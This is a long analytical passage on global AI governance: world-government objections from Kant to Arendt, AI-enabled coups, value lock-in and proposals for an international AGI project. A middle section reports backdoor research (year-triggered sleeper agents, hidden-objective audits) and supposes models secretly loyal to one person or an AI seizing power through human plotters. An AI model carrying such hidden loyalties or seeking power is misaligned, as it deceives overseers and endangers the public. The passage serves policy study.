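An article in IPS Journal by a former OECD official makes a similar criticism of the UN Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026. The heads of AI companies addressed it, and apart from the members' representatives, Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. Nobody spoke for civil society. Many members stressed that the Council should not intrude on the work of other UN agencies, which the article criticizes with the old saying "when everyone is in charge, no one is".

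The former official wants governments to decide what an AI body must do, then give it the expertise and budget to do it. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and a task force against money laundering in 1989. These examples show that new institutions need not take decades to create. But both were specialised and had limited membership at first, so they support filling a gap quickly more than merging all international tasks into one body.

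The article also suggests borrowing a rule from the OECD's work against bribery, where members can approve an assessment of a country even if one of them objects, so no country can single-handedly veto criticism of itself. The rule could help an AI body with many members publish honest findings about the United States or China, unless the country concerned persuaded an ally to object too, but it would not help the body enforce those findings.

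A more practical obstacle is deciding whom to send to an international body. International banking supervision works partly because the officials who meet have similar powers at home. Few countries have an AI ministry, and IPS Journal notes that those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. Their officials could agree on a rule that none of them had the authority to apply, so countries would need stronger national regulators first, or at least at the same time.

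### Matching the body to the task

Handling incident warnings is the task best suited to a single body. One well-known office, staffed at all hours, could have passed OpenAI's notice about Medicare to the right people. The office would need very little power, and states could keep their direct channels as a backup. A single scientific panel is also useful and fairly safe, as long as other researchers are free to contradict it.

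Standards are harder to assign to one body, because countries benefit from comparable tests but also from testing in different ways. A central body could set common terms and a minimum set of tests, and let national institutes add their own. Inspection under a treaty needs at least a common set of records, since a chip that leaves one country should appear in another's register. Centralizing enforcement helps the least as long as the great powers control the means of forcing compliance, and a central body's mistakes would do the most harm there.

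| Task | What one body adds | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Science | One assessment that every government can use, including those that cannot afford their own | Governments water down the findings, or everyone shares the same blind spot |
| Standards | Comparable results, and less repeated testing for companies | An outdated or industry-friendly test applies everywhere |
| Incident warning | One place to report, with one definition of an incident | A missed message leaves everyone uninformed, and states withhold secrets from a body that includes their rivals |
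| Inspection | The same checks for rival states, and records that inspectors can compare across borders | One leak exposes many laboratories' secrets, or a great power refuses entry and leaves a large gap |
| Enforcement | Consistent penalties, and no lenient country for violators to move to | A mistaken or captured body harms everyone, or a great power blocks it |

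## The argument that a world government would be tyrannical

An authority with enough force of its own to overrule the United States and China would be close to a world government, and the usual objection to a world government is that it would become a tyranny. Immanuel Kant made the best-known version of this objection in 1795, and later writers have often repeated his conclusion without his qualifications. The objection combines at least five arguments, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

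### Kant on despotism and anarchy

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argues that states, like people who live near one another without common laws, are always under threat of war. He concludes that reason requires them to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Because states do not want this, he proposes a "negative surrogate", a league that averts war but cannot compel its members and is always in danger of breaking down.

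Later in the essay, Kant prefers a world of separate states, even though they may go to war at any time, to a "universal monarchy" in which one power has outgrown and absorbed the rest. He writes that laws lose their force as the range of government expands, and that a "soulless despotism" destroys the seed of good and finally decays into anarchy. He does not explain each step, but he seems to mean that a distant government cannot apply its laws properly, so its officials rule as they please until nobody obeys them.

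He also uses "despotism" in a technical sense. A government is despotic if it both makes and carries out the laws, so that the ruler treats the public will as his own. A republic gives these two jobs to different people. By this definition, a world government would not be despotic merely because it was large or powerful. Even a small city would be despotic if its assembly both made and carried out every law.

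### Whether Kant rejected every world state

Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), argues that Kant rejected only a world empire formed by one state absorbing the others, and kept a federal world republic as the final goal. Most readers have taken him to reject world government altogether. In Kant's theory, individuals who live without laws may force one another into a state, because even a bad state is better than none. This reasoning does not extend to states, which already have laws inside their borders. If strong states could force weak ones to join a federation, they would set its terms, and might destroy rights that the weaker states' citizens had already won.

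Even a well-meant annexation of a dictatorship would deny its people the chance to decide for themselves. Kleingeld's example of the danger is the philosopher Thomas Carson's 1988 proposal that the great powers could agree on a world state and then compel other nations to join. She reads Kant's league as a first step towards a world republic that states would eventually join willingly, which Kant once expected to take thousands of years. She thinks he favoured a coercive federation in 1784 and later changed his mind, but Katz (2018) argues in *Kant’s ‘Bund’* that even the earlier federation was voluntary.

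Bo Fang, in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (2024), replies that how a state began does not determine how it governs. Kant conceded that civil society usually began with violence. In a 1793 essay, he warned that universal peace under a single head might lead to "the most fearful despotism", as had happened more than once with states that had grown too large. Fang concludes that a world republic would be in greater danger of despotism than existing states, even if every member had joined freely.

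Kleingeld seems right about Kant's ideal, since Kant says that states reject in practice what is correct in theory. But Fang explains Kant's warning better, because the warning is about size, and a federation can become as large by consent as by conquest. In 1797 Kant added that a state of states could become too large to govern or to protect its members, though he still thought it a duty to keep approaching the ideal. His work therefore gives good reason to doubt that a world federation would work, but little reason to reject one in principle.

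### Rawls's shorter version

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), which sets out how just societies should treat one another, the American philosopher John Rawls follows Kant in rejecting world government. In a single sentence, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he argues that a world regime with the legal powers central governments normally have would either be a global despotism or "rule over a fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife" as regions fought for their freedom.

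Kant described despotism decaying into anarchy. Rawls treats the two as alternatives, which proves his point only if no third outcome is possible. He gives no separate reason to rule out a federation that is neither despotic nor constantly at war with itself. Kleingeld objects that Rawls uses Kant's arguments against universal monarchy to avoid discussing the federal alternative.

Rawls also accepted limits on sovereignty. He would let international organisations impose economic sanctions on states that violate human rights, and in grave cases intervene by force. Kleingeld points out that even peaceful, law-abiding societies in the loose confederation Rawls prefers can disagree about something important. If the confederation can enforce a ruling, it starts to resemble the federation he rejected, but without enforcement the societies have no sure way to settle the dispute.

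### Distance and scale

Fang's reconstruction of Kant gives the argument from size a mechanism:

1. A government stays free only if its citizens watch it and can oppose bad laws together.
2. The larger and more remote a government is, the less its citizens watch it and the harder they find it to act together.
3. A world government would be larger and more remote than any existing one.
4. Therefore a world government would be more likely than existing states to become despotic.

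Kant hoped public debate would bring reform, and thought people joined it partly out of love of honour and partly out of self-interest. Fang argues that few people would stay interested in abstract laws for the whole planet or in what officials did on another continent. He cites a research review which found that people take less part in politics in larger municipalities. That supports the second premise, but what is true of large towns may not hold for a government of eight billion people. Size is not the main cause of tyranny among existing states, since North Korea has only about 26 million people.

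The usual reply is to divide power. The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposes several layers of government, each with the final say in only some areas. Citizens could watch their regional government closely, and that government would have lawyers and officials to watch the world government. Courts could strike down laws that exceeded the world government's powers.

Fang answers that local politics cannot serve this purpose, because Kant's sovereign grants all local powers and can take them back. That is a feature of Kant's theory of sovereignty, and a federal constitution is meant to prevent it. The argument is therefore strong against a unitary world state and fairly weak against a federation. It still applies to whatever the federation does centrally. If that includes commanding the only large army, citizens would be furthest from the most dangerous part of their government.

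### No exit or refuge

People who live under a bad government can sometimes leave it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* comes from an opponent of nationalism who wants people to be free to choose their government by moving, and who rejects a global state for that reason. Its authority would be almost impossible to escape. The argument runs as follows:

1. The chance to leave protects people from bad rulers, because it offers refuge to those who go and gives rulers a reason to treat the rest better.
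2. Nobody could leave a government that covered the whole Earth.
3. Elections, rights and courts would not fully replace this protection, since a tyrant could abolish them.
4. Therefore people under a world government would be less well protected from bad rulers.

East Germany illustrates both effects in the first premise. About three million people left before its government closed the border in Berlin in 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, thousands more left by that route, and the East German regime collapsed within months.

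But the ability to leave a country protects far fewer people than the argument suggests. The UN refugee agency counted 123.2 million forcibly displaced people at the end of 2024, and about 60% of them were still inside their own countries. Most people who want to move to another country need permission from its government, which has no obligation to them. The political theorist Luis Cabrera argues in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004) that people need institutions above the state to secure their rights when their own state will not. A world federation could also give everyone the right to move between its regions, as Americans can move from Texas to Vermont, and a court where they could appeal against a brutal regional government.

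A world federation might make it easier to leave a bad regional government than it now is to leave a bad state. But however it divided its powers, people could not leave its central government. The argument therefore holds in the rare case where the central government itself becomes tyrannical, which is also the case people fear most.

### No rival state to check or liberate

Refuge depends on there being another country to receive refugees. Other countries can also oppose a tyranny directly:

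1. Rival states sometimes overthrow tyrannies, and competition with them gives rulers a reason to allow some freedom.
2. A world government would have no rivals.
3. Therefore, if a world government became tyrannical, it would probably last longer than a tyranny does now.

Kant thought that only the danger of war moderated despotism in his day, because a state needs wealth to be powerful and people without freedom do not produce much of it. Fang treats this as a second reason why a world state would be dangerous, since its rulers could let the economy stagnate without fearing a richer neighbour. There are also clear cases of liberation from outside. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1979 ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge, under whom between 1.5 and 2 million people had died.

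An invented example shows how much slower recovery could matter. Suppose a free state has a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny in any decade, and a tyranny has a 20% chance of becoming free again. In the long run, the share of time that a state spends as a tyranny is

chance of falling ÷ (chance of falling + chance of recovering)

which is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If a world state were equally likely to fall but had only a 5% chance of recovering without outside help, the share would be 50%. To bring it back down to 20%, the chance of falling would have to be 1.25% a decade, a quarter of the original figure. Even then the two situations would differ. With many states, about a fifth of them would be tyrannies at any one time and the rest could take in refugees. Under a world state, everyone would live under tyranny for a fifth of the time.

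But rivalry between states has also killed millions of people and has often kept tyrants in power. The two world wars killed at least around 60 million. After Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, China armed them and the United States backed their claim to Cambodia's UN seat, because both countries opposed Vietnam. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish philosopher, argued in *Global Democracy* (2008) that only a world government could deal with war, global injustice and environmental damage, and that an elected world parliament should control it. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in *The Controversial Case for a World Government*, also denies that a world government would have to be tyrannical.

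Tännsjö's position has since become less reassuring. In *From Despotism to Democracy* (2023), he accepts that a world government formed to deal with climate change might begin as a despotism, and hopes that democracy would follow. Anyone convinced by the argument about rivals will think this the worst possible sequence, because the despots would face no outside pressure to step down.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney offers an alternative to choosing between the two dangers. He revives an older republican theory of security in which anarchy and hierarchy both threaten freedom, because nobody restrains one's neighbours under the first or one's ruler under the second. Each can also produce the other. For example, a state that fears invasion raises a large army and centralises power to pay for it, and the government can then use both against its own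 citizens.

Deudney's alternative, which he calls negarchy, is an order in which the members restrain one another and no authority rules them all. As weapons become more destructive, people can harm one another across a larger area, so the restraints have to cover that area too. With nuclear weapons, that area is the world. Deudney wants states to restrict one another's weapons through arms control, and he rejects a hierarchical world state as impractical.

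This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a world order must have a ruler. But Deudney also fears a world state, so his proposal does not show that one would be safe. It is closer to the self-enforcing agreements between rivals discussed earlier, and it has the same weakness, because a state with a large enough lead may stop accepting the restraints. The lack of rivals therefore remains a strong objection to a government that holds all the major weapons, but it is a much weaker objection to an order in which regions keep enough power to resist.

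### Central power as a prize worth a civil war

Kenneth Waltz, the founder of the neorealist school of international relations, was less worried about what a world government would do than about who would control it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he called the prospect "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". His reasoning can be set out like this:

1. A central government can protect its member states from one another only if it is stronger than the strongest of them.
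2. The stronger it is, the more each member gains by controlling it, and the more each has to fear from a rival's control.
3. States with little loyalty to one another would rather fight for control than accept losing it.
4. Therefore a serious attempt to create a world government would lead states to prepare for war over it.

A common government does not guarantee peace. Waltz noted that the bloodiest wars in the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states. The Taiping Rebellion in China may have killed 20 million people. In 1756, Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a related point about a plan for a European federation. He thought only a revolution could bring it about, and that it might do more harm immediately than it would prevent over ages.

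A constitution can lower the stakes of controlling a world government by limiting its powers, sharing out its offices and requiring large majorities for the most dangerous decisions, so that a region loses little if it loses an election. Deudney's main historical example is the early United States, which he calls the Philadelphian system. The states kept their own militias and the federal army was tiny. The system avoided both conquest and tyranny among the free population for more than seventy years, but it tolerated slavery and broke down over it in a war that killed at least 600,000 people.

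The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state would be stable once it existed. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), he argues that people and groups fight for recognition as equals as well as for safety, so any order that denies some of them recognition gives them a reason to keep fighting. As weapons improve, small groups can do more damage, and powerful states find it harder to ignore their demands. The struggle can settle down only when a common authority protects everyone's equal standing and alone decides when force is legitimate.

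Wendt's world state would be looser than the one Waltz feared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a state could leave national armies in place and need not have a single leader whose decisions were final. Wendt argues that a despotic world state would be unstable because it would deny its subjects recognition.

Wendt's argument is only partly reassuring. An order can be unstable in his sense and still last for centuries, as slavery did, and automated repression might help a despotism last even longer. His theory also describes the outcome of the struggle, while Waltz warns mainly about what happens along the way. If either Washington or Beijing expected the other to dominate a future world army, both would start arming long before they exchanged any recognition.

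Waltz's first two premises also create a problem for the federal reply. A centre too weak to be worth capturing may also be too weak to make a great power obey, and strengthening it gives states more reason to try to capture it. Waltz's argument seems the strongest of the five, at least while a few states are far stronger than the rest and distrust one another. It would be much weaker if no single member were strong enough to threaten the others.

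### The loss of plural political life

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who fled Nazi Germany, did not trust a world government to guarantee human rights. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she wrote that a highly organised humanity might one day decide quite democratically that it would be better off without some of its members. Yet she had more reason than most to want rights that did not depend on one state. She argued in the same book that people who belong to no state lose the rights that supposedly belong to every human being, and she had been stateless herself from 1937, when Germany took away her citizenship, until she became an American in 1951.

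Hannah Arendt's later essay on the philosopher Karl Jaspers adds an objection that would apply even to a gentle world government. She defined a citizen as "a citizen among citizens of a country among countries". A single authority with a monopoly of force over the Earth would end political life as she understood it.

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, makes a more practical case in *Arguing about War* (2004). He doubts that a global state could accommodate the range of cultures and religions that now exist, since many orthodox religions can pass on their way of life only with some separation from the rest of the world. He also thinks people pursue their different values best where many agents are at work, and calls the hope of a single enlightened agent a delusion. Together, the two make this argument:

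1. Political freedom, and many ways of life, need separate communities that make their own laws and limit one another's power.
2. A world state would put one authority above all of them and tend to make them more alike.
3. What they would lose is valuable even if the authority were elected and mild.
4. Therefore a world state would do serious harm even if it never became cruel.

Federalists answer that a world state could limit itself to keeping the peace. Wendt's version would not have to take charge of culture, the economy or local politics. The political theorist Nancy Kokaz even argues that local communities may need a global state to protect them from the homogenising effects of global capitalism.

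Sovereign states have also done much to impose uniformity on their people. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire reported to the French revolutionary government that only about three million of the country's some 28 million people spoke French properly, and he recommended wiping out the regional languages. A Breton speaker might have done better under a distant federation that had no interest in which language he used.

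Arendt's objection depends heavily on her definition of politics. If a citizen must belong to one country among several, a unitary world state rules out citizenship, but a federation of countries need not. She herself favoured a federal order whose units check one another. Walzer's argument is harder to answer when the centre has to enforce human rights. Suppose a religious community refuses to send girls to secondary school. A world court can help the girls only by ordering the community to send them, which weakens the community's way of life. Walzer is right that something would be lost, though many of the girls might welcome the change.

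### An authority over AI alone

Some of the five arguments are much weaker against a body limited to one technology, and the strength of others depends on how much the body controls.

| Argument | Force against an authority over AI alone |
|---|---|
| Distance and scale | Moderate. It would decide far fewer matters, but few voters could follow the technical ones |
| No exit | Weak for a dissident, who could still change countries. Strong for a developer or patient who needs a system that the authority has banned everywhere |
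| No rival | Moderate. States could still resist it by force, but none could lawfully try a different rule and show that it worked better |
| Prize | Weak for an inspectorate. Strong for an agency that owns the most capable models or can switch off other countries' chips |
| Loss of plural life | Weak if it only limits dangerous capabilities. Strong if it decides what values every model must follow |

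Wrongly banning a medical model would be a bad mistake but not tyranny. The authority could limit the harm by putting expiry dates on its rules and allowing supervised trials in one country. It could also leave the values that models express to national law. Indonesia and Sweden could then set different rules on what a chatbot may say about religion while accepting the same limit on help with biological weapons.

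The risk that states would try to capture the agency is harder to remove through institutional design, because an agency able to compel great powers must itself be powerful. If it alone ran the world's most capable models, and those models could break into any military network, whoever took control of its staff or servers would gain an advantage over every army. The United States and China would each try to place loyal people inside the agency, and each might keep a secret project in case the other succeeded, which would revive the race the agency was founded to stop.

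## How advanced AI changes the risk of tyranny

Every past tyrant depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, had rivals abroad and eventually died. Advanced AI could weaken several of these limits at once. That would increase the danger from a world authority that became tyrannical, but also from a divided world, where whoever won a race for AI might gain the same power with no constitution to limit it.

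### What ended past tyrannies

The people closest to a dictator have usually been the greatest threat to him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to coups by insiders, a tenth to popular uprisings and one in twenty to foreign intervention.

Revolts also tend to need help from inside the regime, because an unarmed crowd rarely wins if soldiers are willing to shoot. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. A KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where opponents of the coup had gathered, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

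Bryan Caplan, an American economist, examined the most extreme regimes in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments try to remake human nature, and they control the economy, the media and the armed forces to do so. Nazi Germany had no serious opposition at home and fell only because it lost a war. Stalin and Mao remained secure in power even while millions starved. Both ruled until they died, and their successors then eased the terror.

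Caplan concludes that tyrannies were most vulnerable at succession, because a new leader might no longer believe in the system. Much of this loss of belief came from senior officials seeing that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with the outside world, but it would then fall behind its rivals and eventually risk defeat.

### Caplan's case against world government

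A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival, as Fang also warned. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable, so having several states protects freedom only if some of them are free.

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. In a 2008 Econlib post, he acknowledges the guesswork but says such a government is probably more likely than most people think.

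Caplan's estimates do not fit the rest of his chapter well. A 25% risk with one country and a 5% risk overall are compatible only if the chance of the world becoming one country is 20% or less. But he writes that world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means at least 50%, the overall risk should be at least 12.5%.

The gap between 0.1% and 25% also does not measure the danger that a planned federation would add. The 25% covers every route to a single country, including conquest, although Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically. The 0.1% applies only if the world stays divided, and a government cannot ensure that by refusing to join a federation.

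Caplan also argues that people in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news, so their leaders often miss approaching disasters. A tyrannical authority over AI might therefore be bad at the safety work that justified creating it. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have often exaggerated the need for drastic action.

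### Rulers who need fewer people

Caplan worried about brain scans that expose doubters and medicines that keep a dictator alive. AI might offer a more direct way to stay in power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy.

One route to tyranny is for a president to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally, if such systems could do their work. A KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991, but a robot unit would refuse such an order only if someone had built it to refuse.

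The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might train a model to pass every security test but obey him once the army had installed it. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist.

Replacing people entirely with machines would be hard. Robots need fuel, repairs and factories, and until machines can provide those too, the technicians can go on strike. But partial replacement would still help a dictator, because a ruler who needs 10,000 loyal people instead of 500,000 can choose them more carefully and pay each of them far more.

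Surveillance is the part of this argument with the best evidence. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, because such regimes already controlled the public and the real threat came from sceptics inside the party. The East German case supports his view. The regime fell even though its secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million.

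Research on China suggests that AI can at least reduce protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest with local governments' purchases of facial recognition. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest, and it seemed to suppress later protests. To test whether the technology caused the drop, the economists looked at weather that usually brings people onto the streets, and found that it led to less unrest in places that had bought more. This shows an effect on protests, which have removed fairly few dictators. AI that read every official's messages might also expose disloyal insiders, though careful ones would avoid putting anything in writing.

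### Safeguards against an AI-enabled coup

Davidson and colleagues want developers to make and enforce rules against such misuse, check models for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has sole access. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

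Experiments suggest that secret loyalties would be hard to remove but possible to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. An outside auditor would therefore need that kind of access, which a developer planning a coup would try to deny.

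Sharing the best systems also conflicts with keeping them away from criminals. The conflict is manageable if a legislature, the courts and several agencies get supervised access, since that spreads power without publishing the model. But a leader staging a coup could cut off this access, so each institution would need a copy that the leader could not switch off.

A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that human plotters would make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to carry out the coup, and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time. Even if the coup succeeded, its leader might therefore only appear to be in charge.

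### Lock-in

Even an automated tyranny would face the problem of succession, unless machines could also preserve the ruler's aims after his death. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could do this. The paper is about lock-in, where a political order or set of values becomes so secure that nobody can later change it.

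The argument has three parts:

1. An institution could store its values in digital minds, with error correction and copies in many places, so that they would not fade as a founder's wishes do.
2. It could stop its AI staff from drifting by restarting the original version for important decisions, or by taking a majority vote among many copies.
3. If it already dominated the world's economy and armed forces, it could prevent anyone from building a rival.

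Having copies of an AI vote would help keep its values fixed. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting the same way, five or more would do so only about 0.09% of the time. The vote would not help if one misleading experience changed all the copies together. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that an institution might have to avoid some kinds of philosophical reflection, or even halt technological progress, to keep its values fixed.

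*AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This is a claim about feasibility, and it depends on someone solving the problem of making AI pursue its intended aims. Holden Karnofsky, who takes lock-in seriously, described his own case for it as "pretty hand-wavy" in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*. *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but nobody has tested its methods on an institution of any size.

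Getting to that point would also be difficult. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. The third part of the argument assumes that the regime is already dominant. A world authority with its own army and frontier AI would start much closer to dominance than any existing state.

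The methods that could lock in a tyranny could also enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a rule that people make decisions democratically. But even the founders of a decent world order could lock in a moral mistake that their descendants would want to correct.

### How an AGI project could become a world government

Nobody has to found a world government for one to emerge. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers how the first project to build AGI might turn into one. Forethought calls the note work in progress and its recommendations "weakly held". They concern what would become more desirable if this scenario is taken seriously, leaving other considerations aside. The reasoning runs as follows:

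1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own governing board.
2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that it soon produces superintelligence, a process known as an intelligence explosion.
3. The project can then automate most of the economy, build an army and disarm other powers.
4. If nobody stops it in time, the project decides what happens to the world next, even if it chooses to give power back.

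The first step assumes that the board can control the system. If it can't, the AI holds the power. In *AI will create a World Government*, Straus (2025) considers this outcome likely and predicts that the first AGI would set up its own world government, but he gives little argument for this.

The second step depends on how fast capability grows and how long the acceleration lasts. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its rival. Its systems are about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. But if progress stops after three doublings, the lead never exceeds eightfold and the rival soon catches up.

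The third step is the most speculative, as Forethought acknowledges. A better model does not immediately provide mines, factories or robots, and a nuclear-armed state could threaten to retaliate while the project was building them. The project would have to be very confident that it could disable all of that state's submarines and missiles, since the few it missed could destroy several cities.

Other countries could also interrupt the fourth step by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until the project shared its model. Caplan thought modern communications made it highly implausible that a first mover could keep a breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. Open-weight models currently follow the leading models within months, which supports his view. They would do little to prevent domination if the decisive period lasted only weeks, or if one project controlled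 the supply of chips.

### The proposal for a coalition of democracies

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its home state could seize it. A group of governments would be harder to stop, since it would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Forethought still favours such a group over a single government, accepting a higher chance of a world government to reduce the chance that that government would be a dictatorship.

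Its reasoning rests on a simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy would try to make the project autocratic. If four leaders had to cooperate to do this, and their intentions were independent, the chance would be 0.2 to the fourth power, or 0.16%. But their intentions may not be independent, because democratic leaders face the same wars and panics. If there were a 2% chance of a crisis that made every leader cooperate, the risk would be at least 2%, however many countries joined.

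Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as the AI's aims or the release of a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders. The assumption that several leaders must cooperate therefore holds only for major decisions, and only while the United States obeys the rules. Its 52% share would also let the United States block any major decision.

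Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over. The project would encrypt the model and divide it among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock it. The leaders of all nine would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. These safeguards are better than a promise alone, but they would have to work when the United States had the most to gain from defeating them. An operator has to unlock a model to run it, and soldiers at a data centre might disconnect a kill switch.

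Forethought gives three reasons for leaving out a global democracy. First, the United States would probably refuse to share that much power. Second, going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to eight billion adds less than two more. Third, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their own country, compared with 31% in the countries likely to take part.

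The first reason is strong, but the second is a weak justification for ruling people. The nine founders together have fewer than 800 million inhabitants, so over 90% of humanity would have no equal say. Having a variety of moral views among those in charge doesn't mean that everyone else has consented. The survey is also modest evidence, since a person who wants a strong leader at home may not want foreigners to choose one for the world.

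Fixed, weighted votes are meant to prevent a country from gaining power by creating millions of digital citizens, which might happen if votes followed population. They also avoid giving small states far more influence per person than large ones, as one vote per country would. But Forethought concedes that the weights could become very disproportionate over time.

The arrangement would therefore be temporary, and a definitive agreement would replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. It is modelled on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded under interim rules in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that talks on permanent rules began in 1969 and that the rules took effect in 1973. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.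 The AGI project would have no comparable competitor, because its members would agree not to train frontier models outside it. When the interim term ended, the strongest member might see no reason to accept a smaller share.

The project would offer excluded countries cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and promises to respect their sovereignty. Forethought fears that without such reassurance, these countries might steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack. The project could easily deliver access and equity early on, but its promise to respect their sovereignty is harder to believe because it could disarm them, especially as they would hold no kill switch.

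*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* instead proposes leaving AGI with companies, within a framework set by government, and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. This could spread the profits quickly and avoid founding a new superpower. It would spread control much less than profits, because a foreign shareholder cannot stop the host government from taking over the company.

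### If nobody builds a world authority

Power could still become concentrated if governments reject a single world authority. Rival governments that fear one another's AI have a reason to race and to skimp on safety, as in the race model discussed earlier. They also have reasons to keep projects secret, limit access to a few trusted people and give the leader direct command, all of which make an AI-enabled coup easier. If one project then gains a decisive lead, people in other countries will have no vote in how it is run, and there will be no agreed date for its power to end.

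The winner of an AI race might be a dictatorship, a democracy that becomes one during the emergency, or a company. Forethought warns that a chief executive could outwit or ignore the board, and that a government trying to prevent this might hastily take over the company. Opponents of world government therefore have to explain what would prevent a race from accidentally producing one.

Opponents of a single world authority can argue that a race to build advanced AI may have no winner. Several projects with similar abilities could keep one another in check for decades, in which case a planned monopoly would create the risk of tyranny it was supposed to prevent. This argument is strong if AI progresses gradually and rivals can copy advances quickly, but weak if a lead of a few months can become permanent.

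Whether a world authority would reduce the risk of tyranny depends partly on how likely a race is to leave one state or company in control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that chance is 30%, and there is a 40% chance that such a winner rules tyrannically. The risk of tyranny by that route is 12%, so a planned authority with a 10% risk would be safer. If the chance of a single winner is only 5%, the risk falls to 2%, and very few designs for a world authority could credibly be called safer than that.

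| | Planned coalition | One government wins the race | One company wins the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would hold power | The founders' leaders, with the United States deciding most matters | A national leader and the few officials with access to the AI | The chief executive or the largest shareholders |
| What could check them | Other founders' votes, keys and kill switches, and elections in each country | Courts, voters and officials at home, and foreign threats before the lead is decisive | The board, employees and a home government that notices in time |
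| Whether it could be undone | At the end of the interim term, if the shared controls still work | By change at home, or if the winner chooses to give up power | By a government takeover, at least until the company can resist one |

The coalition's main advantage is that its members can agree on checks before anyone has the power to ignore them. Its main disadvantage is that it deliberately creates the monopoly, while a race may never produce one. An international inspectorate that owned no frontier models would be much easier to undo than any of the three, because a state could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did. The same weakness limits how much an inspectorate could do to stop a race.

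## Whether a people of billions could govern itself: theories and voting rules

An authority strong enough to stop an AI race would be less dangerous if the people under it could vote out its leaders. No election has had more than about a billion eligible voters, and a world election would have more than five billion. Sceptics doubt that so large an electorate could govern itself, or that people with so little in common would accept one another's votes.

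### Montesquieu, Madison and the size of a republic

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), argued that a republic can survive only in a small territory, where people can more easily understand their common interest. In a large republic, he wrote, some citizens become rich enough to gain by oppressing the rest, and the public good gives way to "a thousand private views". Rousseau likewise thought that the social tie weakens as a state grows.

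Larger neighbours could conquer small republics, so Montesquieu proposed that small republics form a confederation. He also expected the confederation to resist usurpers, because anyone who seized one member would face the independent forces of the others. A world federation that held all the major weapons itself would lack this protection. A world federation would also have no foreign enemy, so it would need some other purpose, such as preventing wars between its members or controlling AI.

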